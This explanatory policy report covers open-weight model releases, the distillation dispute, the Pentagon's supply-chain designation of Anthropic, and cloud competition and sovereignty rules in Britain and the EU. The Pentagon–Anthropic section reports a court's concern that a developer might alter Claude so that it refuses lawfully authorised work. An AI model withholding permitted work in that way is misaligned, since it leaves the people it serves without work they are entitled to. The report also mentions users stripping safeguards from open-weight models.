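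Staged release is the only one of these that a Chinese developer has clearly chosen for safety reasons. In August 2026 Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was responsible, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install an important update, and users could remove the safeguards once they had the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers of openness, which could restrict the most dangerous ones to selected users for much longer. However, a developer that waits may lose customers to rivals that release sooner.

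Compulsory testing has support from people who disagree about much else. Anthropic wants it for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, prefers it to a ban on models from one country. Testers would have to remove an open model's safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because users can remove them too. Failing the test would also need to have a consequence, but letting officials block publication would raise the free-speech problems described earlier. The federal review framework currently exempts American open models.

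Limits on hosting would target the companies that run open models for other people. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but argues that companies providing access are often in the best position to act. They can watch for misuse and close accounts, as closed-model providers can. A serious attacker could avoid these companies by running a private copy. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight B200 chips could hold that in memory and would cost about $24 an hour at the rates used earlier.

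A ban on government use has a narrower purpose. In early 2025 Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's app from government devices, largely because of worries about where users' data would go. Those worries are a good reason to avoid a hosted Chinese model, but an agency that runs the weights on its own servers sends no data to China. A hidden weakness in the model would still be a problem, and testers cannot easily rule one out. Members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 to keep federal agencies from using AI from China and three other countries, with some exceptions, but the bill would not affect private companies or criminals.

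In July 2026 the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). By mid-October it had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation. Z.ai's history suggests that a listing would do little to stop releases. BIS listed the company, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025, and in June 2026 the company released what CAISI considered probably the most capable open model in the world.

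### The distillation dispute

American officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers have kept the lag short by copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

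Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The more important disagreement is about how much it helps Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models but not past them. All of these sources have an interest in the answer, and nobody has published a test that separates the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research.

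Providers can act against distillation without a new law by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that work together and limiting unusual use. This is hard because, by Anthropic's figures, accounts used for distillation averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. The government can share information about suspicious accounts between companies and punish the developers behind them. But developers keep the answers they collected before an account was closed, and they can also learn from American models whose weights anyone can download, such as Ergo.

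If distillation is a large part of why the lag is short, stopping it would give defenders more time. Open models would also remain free for everyone to use, which makes distillation a better target than publication. The benefit would be smaller if Chinese companies could make up the difference with more chips, so action against distillation would work best alongside chip controls.

### If only one country restricts releases

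R Street's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can get it easily. The same question applies to countries, and Raschka's figures allow a rough answer for December 2026.

If the United States alone had stopped open releases of advanced models, Ergo would not have come out, but attackers could still have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, so they would not have been delayed. If China alone had stopped them, and no third country had a better model than Ergo, the best open model would have been six months behind instead of three, which could have delayed attackers by about three months. These figures are for general ability, so the delay could be different for hacking or biology.

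An American restriction would also have drawbacks. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would probably not slow China and would lead universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere to build on Chinese ones. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had warned that the wide use of Chinese open models could change which countries rely on each other for technology. The United States would then have less influence over how developers test open models and what safeguards they include.

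Chip controls can affect Chinese releases without Beijing's agreement, because a company cannot publish a model it is unable to train. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute has left the country about two years behind the United States. The lag on published tests is only a few months, so chip controls have evidently not been enough to keep capable Chinese models off the internet. The controls may still have delayed or weakened those models.

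US restrictions would have more effect if Beijing also restricted its own companies. In July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on publishing them, according to CNAS (2026), citing Reuters. Beijing has its own reasons to worry about hacking and biological weapons, and Amodei thinks some cooperation on biological weapons may be possible. If the October draft became law and stopped the most capable Chinese releases, the best new open models would probably be American. Whether the US government let Amazon publish the next Ergo would then make a real difference to what attackers could download.

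## Governments as customers, regulators and dependants of cloud companies

Amazon publishes Ergo, owns part of Anthropic, and reported the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June order. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells computing to the Pentagon. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission brought AWS and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, under the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms.

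Governments buy from cloud companies, regulate how they compete, and run public services that would stop without them. These roles often conflict. A defence ministry that sets strict security conditions may exclude the small providers a competition authority wants to help, and a health service that cannot replace its supplier has little bargaining power. Proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs also conflict with competition goals, because three big providers would be easier to supervise than the thirty small ones a competition authority would prefer.

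### Setting rules by buying

A government can demand things as a customer that it has no power to demand as a regulator. In the United States, the main example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress put into law in 2022. A cloud service that handles federal agencies' unclassified data generally needs FedRAMP authorisation.

The provider describes how its service meets over 300 security requirements for data of moderate sensitivity, or over 400 for the most sensitive unclassified data. An independent assessor tests the service. In the traditional process, an agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse its work. The provider must keep reporting weaknesses after the service is authorised.

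The Defense Department adds its own requirements, graded by the data's sensitivity, up to information classified as secret. Its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, dates from December 2022. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete under it for orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

These rules protect the government's data but do not cover what other customers do, and a provider can confine the extra security to a separate government cloud. Nobody could have learned from FedRAMP whether a Shanghai company was training a model in the next building. Authorisation can also cost a provider more than a million dollars, which is a burden for start-ups because, unlike Microsoft, they cannot spread it over many contracts. The programme began simplifying its process in 2025, partly to reduce that burden.

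### Microsoft's engineers in China

For nearly a decade Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, as Dudley and Burke (2025) report in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. The Pentagon required people who handled sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had "digital escorts" in the United States supervise the foreign engineers. But the escorts often knew much less than the engineers, so they could not reliably tell a repair from sabotage.

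Top Pentagon officials said they had not known that Microsoft was using engineers in China to work on the Pentagon's cloud systems until the news site ProPublica exposed the practice in July 2025. Microsoft promised that month to stop, and the Pentagon tightened its requirements for contractors in September. In December President Trump signed a defence policy law that bars anyone based in China or certain other adversary countries from those systems.

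The case shows that a customer can act quickly but may know little about how its supplier works. Microsoft gave up the practice within days of a public complaint from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, long before Congress passed a law. But the old rule had been in the contract all along, and the Pentagon had not found out how Microsoft was meeting it. The new ban is harder to work around because it applies to access from certain countries, with or without an escort, though someone still has to check where each engineer is.

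### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers also set conditions on how governments use their services. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for national security work but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on the 26th.

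A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. Hegseth went further, formally declaring on 3 March that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The designation also barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

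Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation | Anthropic asks for a review |
| April | The block stays in place | The court declines to pause the other designation |
| August | Lin rules the designation unlawful | Decision pending |
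| September | Ruling stands | The court upholds the designation, 2–1 |

Lin's March order left the department free to choose other suppliers (Semafor, *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). She objected to the government punishing Anthropic, and in August she found that it had acted "based on a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after calling it a risk, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

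The Washington court took the department's fear more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The wording of the statutes may help explain the different results. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 procurement law at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", a term that is easier to apply to an American company with strong views about its product.

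In practice, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work, despite the ruling in California. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but Huamani describes the removal as still under way on the 25th, so replacing the model was evidently slow even for a customer determined to do it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Katsas's reasoning could affect other AI companies. A hosted model's developer can change how the model behaves at any time, and every usage restriction is a sign that it might. If that is enough to make a supplier a security risk, a developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon has a strong reason to impose no restrictions. But if the government could not treat such a supplier as a risk, the company's managers could decide during a war which lawful operations its software supports. A contract that fixed the permitted uses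 and required notice of any change to the model would solve much of both problems, but only if the two sides could agree on the uses.

Government agencies also dealt with Anthropic in different ways. The Pentagon was removing Claude while the Commerce Department was getting early access to Anthropic's next models.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers in Europe. The company's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. It then disabled some cloud storage and AI services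 for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

Microsoft said it reached this conclusion without looking at the customer's content. It used its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, much as a provider might use invoices to detect a large training run. Microsoft had those records before the newspapers reported anything, but had not acted on them.

The withdrawal was narrow, as Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity and other services to Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, apparently planning to use AWS instead. Deleting an account is therefore a weak sanction against a customer that has had seven weeks' warning and can afford another provider.

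When a government signs a contract, it can try to prevent the company from later withdrawing its service. Israel's Nimbus agreement with Google and Amazon, worth about $1.2 billion, reportedly bars them from cutting off government bodies even if those bodies break the companies' ordinary terms. The Pentagon demanded something similar from Anthropic, but only after it had started using the product.

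Unlike the customers in these two disputes, many public bodies have no other supplier to turn to, and competition authorities have been investigating why.

### Britain's findings on AWS and Microsoft

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) measured revenue shares in Britain and the European Economic Area together.

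| Provider | Infrastructure (IaaS), 2024 | Platforms (PaaS), 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider in a year. Some face fees for moving their data out (egress fees). Others have built software around features that work differently on a rival's cloud, or lack staff who know the rival's system. As an illustration, the Competition and Markets Authority calculated that customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year if these problems made prices 5 per cent too high, but it did not establish the size of the overcharge.

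The CMA also found that Microsoft uses its software to favour its own cloud. Companies that run Windows Server or Microsoft's database software on AWS or Google often pay more, or get less, than they would on Azure. For some products, Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more than it charges its own cloud customers. Microsoft and AWS criticised the CMA's report, according to ITPro's *'Misses the mark': Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

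The CMA found that few customers rented AI chips, and that those who did were mainly developers of AI models. It also found that AI played a limited role in how other customers chose a cloud provider, but expected this role to grow.

The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on each company. In March 2026 the board chose not to open strategic market status investigations and instead accepted voluntary changes from both companies. The law firm Macfarlanes calls the decision not to investigate a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. According to The Stack, customers can now transfer their data free when they move a single service away from AWS or Azure, not only when they leave entirely. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's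 British business, took no part in the decision.

The board opened a case on Microsoft's business software in May, and on 16 October it proposed to give the company strategic market status there. It said the same day more could be done on cloud services. In November it began collecting evidence on two technical obstacles to switching: the systems that control who can log in, and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

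Voluntary changes reached customers sooner than a designation would have. But egress fees were the easiest obstacle to remove. At typical list prices, which start at 9 US cents a gigabyte and fall to 5 for large volumes, moving 1,000 terabytes costs about $54,000. An organisation with that much data would probably spend far more rewriting its software.

### The EU's gatekeeper decision

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. A service normally qualifies by meeting numerical thresholds, including at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. No cloud service had met those thresholds, because cloud companies mostly sell to businesses under contracts that make individual users hard to count. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, puts AWS's share of the world cloud market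 at 28 per cent, Azure's at 21 per cent and Google's at 14 per cent.

The Commission can also designate a company after an investigation, and it opened one on each service in November 2025. It reached a preliminary view in June 2026 and designated both on 8 December. It cited their size, other businesses' dependence on them, and technical features that make leaving difficult. It added that heavy investment in AI services was reinforcing their position (The Brussels Times, *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026). The CMA had found little such effect sixteen months earlier.

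AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply with the DMA, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. They will have to let customers move data continuously and in real time, and must not stop users from switching between software services offered on their clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the act's other duties were designed for cloud services. A separate investigation into whether the DMA suits the cloud is still open.

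Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google's growing power (Foo, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, 2026). Microsoft has a point about growth, but by the CMA's figures Google's share of the infrastructure market was at most a third of Amazon's or Microsoft's.

The EU's Data Act reaches further, giving switching rights to customers of nearly all cloud providers. Since September 2025 a customer has been able to leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or explain why it needs longer, up to seven months. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) cautions that moving an application is a separate problem from fees and remains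 the hard part.

The rights are probably narrower for AI than they sound. A bank could take its documents and logs from a hosted model's provider, but the provider could argue that the weights of a model it fine-tuned for the bank are the provider's trade secret.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| CMA on AWS's and Microsoft's clouds | Voluntary changes, which the CMA is monitoring | No fixed date |
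| CMA on Microsoft's business software | Proposed designation | Final decision due by mid-February 2027 |
| DMA designation of AWS and Azure | In force; Amazon plans to sue | Compliance by June 2027 |
| DMA inquiry into the cloud sector | Open | Commission aimed to report by about May 2027 |
| Data Act switching rights | In force | Switching charges end on 12 January 2027 |

### Depending on a few suppliers

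Microsoft's email, Teams and other services failed around the world from 12 to 14 November 2026. In Britain, almost all NHS trusts lost email, some hospitals cancelled operations, and courts postponed hearings. As many as 99 per cent of civil servants use Microsoft for communication, according to *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026). The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the outage had no major effects on critical services but could have been more serious if it had lasted longer.

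About 95 per cent of British public bodies bought services from the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, in 2023/24. The public sector spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers, of which £9.9 billion went to these companies or their resellers (Stan, *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*, 2026). The government should be able to bargain hard as such a large buyer, but it could not tell a parliamentary committee how much it spent on technology or with whom, according to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah (UK Parliament, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026).

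Politicians in several countries responded to the outage by calling for "digital sovereignty". Microsoft attributed the failure to a technical problem in its network, which a British or French monopoly could also have had. The outage is good evidence for using more than one supplier, but it offers little evidence on whether the supplier should be European, which depends on what people mean by sovereignty.

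### Three meanings of "sovereign cloud"

Companies sell quite different things under this name:

- **Data residency** means that the customer's data stays in a given country or region, including backups.
- **Operational control** means that local people run the service, hold the encryption keys and can keep it going if a foreign supplier stops helping.
- **Legal immunity** means that a foreign government cannot order the provider to hand over data or cut off the customer.

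Data residency is the easiest to provide, and a customer of an ordinary American cloud gets much of it by choosing a data centre in Frankfurt. But it gives no protection against an American court, which can give orders to the company's managers in Seattle.

### What the CLOUD Act allows

Microsoft refused in 2013 to give American investigators emails it stored in Dublin, and won in an appeals court. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is.

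Suppose a Paris developer keeps a model's weights on an American company's servers in Frankfurt, and an American prosecutor suspects the developer of training the model on stolen code. If the prosecutor shows a judge probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime, the judge can issue a warrant requiring the company to produce them. The company must comply even if only its German subsidiary can reach the server, as long as it controls the subsidiary. The court may also forbid the company from telling the developer. Prosecutors can obtain some account records with less than a warrant.

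The act covers only particular data in a particular investigation, so it does not give officials free access to European servers. It also doesn't require the provider to break encryption. Justice Department policy is to approach a business customer directly when that would not harm the investigation. If an order conflicts with foreign law, the provider can use the act's procedure to ask a court to cancel it, but only where the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. At the end of 2025, Britain and Australia had agreements in force and the EU did not. Without an agreement, the provider can still ask the court to weigh the foreign country's interests.

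The EU's data protection regulation does not allow a provider to transfer personal data solely because a foreign court has ordered it, and the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent unlawful foreign access to non-personal data. A provider that receives a US warrant may therefore have to break either US or EU law.

Intelligence agencies have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which do not require a warrant for each foreigner abroad. The power to switch a service off comes from sanctions and, since June, perhaps from export controls, not from either law. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

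### An American-owned cloud with European staff

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg in January 2026, is a good test of the three meanings. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. It runs separately from Amazon's other clouds, through German companies whose managers and staff live in the EU. Amazon says that the cloud could keep running if its connection to the rest of the world failed, and that the staff have access to a copy of the source code.

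The AWS European Sovereign Cloud satisfies data residency requirements. It also does well on operational control in normal times, since it can run without engineers in Seattle, but it would struggle if it were cut off for long from its parent, which writes the software and buys the chips. It probably isn't immune from American law, because Amazon still owns it. The local managers might refuse an American order, and German law might support them, but an American court could put pressure on Amazon until the managers gave in or Amazon replaced them.

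The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Arrangement | Data stays in the EU | Europeans run it | Out of reach of US data demands | Could continue after a US cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud, ordinary Frankfurt site | Mostly | No | No | No |
| American-owned, EU-located and locally staffed | Yes | Yes, day to day | Probably not | For a time |
| American software run by a European-owned company | Yes | Yes | Largely | Until it needs updates |
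| European provider with its own software | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes, but it may need American chips |

The last two rows are only "largely" because a European company with business abroad can also face foreign orders. In 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order for the French provider OVHcloud to produce data it held outside Canada.

Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, so that the provider can hand over only unreadable data. Encryption is less useful for AI because a model has to process readable text. Confidential computing can partly shield data from the provider during processing, but the customer has to trust the American company that designed the chip.

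### European sovereignty rules

France has the strictest well-known standard. SecNumCloud, a certificate from its cybersecurity agency, requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits non-European ownership to 24 per cent for any one shareholder and 39 per cent in total. A 2024 law requires French state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data from foreign authorities when they use a commercial cloud. AWS's Brandenburg cloud could not get the certificate without a change of owner. S3NS, which runs Google's technology and is controlled by the French defence group Thales, received it in December 2025.

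Germany's equivalent, C5, mainly requires providers to disclose which laws apply to them and leaves customers to judge the risk. This difference has delayed a common European certificate since 2020. Early drafts required immunity from foreign law for the highest level of certification. A 2024 draft dropped that requirement, but the EU had still not adopted the scheme by the end of 2025.

In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years, and scored them on eight aspects of sovereignty, including ownership, operations and the supply chain. As with FedRAMP, the buyer writes the standard. Scoring is more useful than a single label because a hospital may care most about keeping its data private and a power company about staying online. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add EU-wide rules.

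### What changed after June 2026

Until the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Europeans mostly worried that American officials might read their data. The June order concerned loss of access instead, and none of the usual remedies would have helped. The order covered both models by name and applied to foreign users everywhere, so a customer using Fable 5 through a data centre in Brandenburg would have lost it along with everyone else.

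It also exposed a weakness in the companies' promises. In April 2025 Microsoft had pledged to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could take over. That is a serious commitment to customers whose servers are still running when the case begins, but it offers much less protection if the provider has only 90 minutes to comply, as Anthropic did. There is also no copy of Fable 5 in Switzerland that anyone could run.

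European law changed much less than the debate about relying on American technology. Thirteen days after the order, the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it intended to designate them, but it had already been investigating them for seven months. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* that the November outage coincided with a meeting of EU leaders on AI in Dublin, and that President Macron and the French AI company Mistral renewed their calls to rely less on American technology. Britain still has no digital sovereignty strategy. Murray pointed instead to £500 million for a sovereign AI fund and £1 billion for AI hardware. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, told Breese that this focus on AI neglects older problems in the cloud.

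A customer could use a better American model for everyday work and keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a backup, provided it tests the backup often enough to know that it works.

### The companies' answer and the cost of leaving

American providers argue that the risk is small in practice. AWS says that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it has not given the American government, in response to any request, content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. When the French Senate asked a Microsoft executive in June 2025 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, he said that he could not, but that it had never happened. Such a record is less reassuring to a defence ministry than to a retailer, because the ministry has to plan for relations with Washington getting worse.

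The companies also point to quality and price, and some of their critics agree about quality. Powell told Breese that for now there isn't necessarily a British product good enough to replace what the public sector buys. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, another think tank, said it would be "totally impossible" to drop Microsoft and Amazon at once, and recommended spreading critical services over a couple more providers. That would limit the damage from a fault at one company, but wouldn't help against an order from American authorities if all the providers were American.

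The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has shown that a government can at least partly end its reliance on a big technology company. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email software, and it is replacing Microsoft Office on most of its computers. The state expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, compared with €9 million of one-off spending that year. Those figures leave out much of the time staff spend learning new programs. Office software is also easier to replace than a cloud platform on which an agency has built hundreds of its own applications.

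Cost estimates for the whole of Europe differ too much to be very useful. Supporters of "EuroStack", an investment programme for European alternatives from chips to software, put its cost at €300 billion over ten years. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group with funding from American technology companies, put the cost of replacing what Europe now uses at more than €5 trillion, on the assumption that Europe would try to rebuild nearly everything. A government that only wanted to keep hospitals and tax offices running through a cut-off would need to spend far less than either figure, but it would first have to find out whose servers their systems run on.
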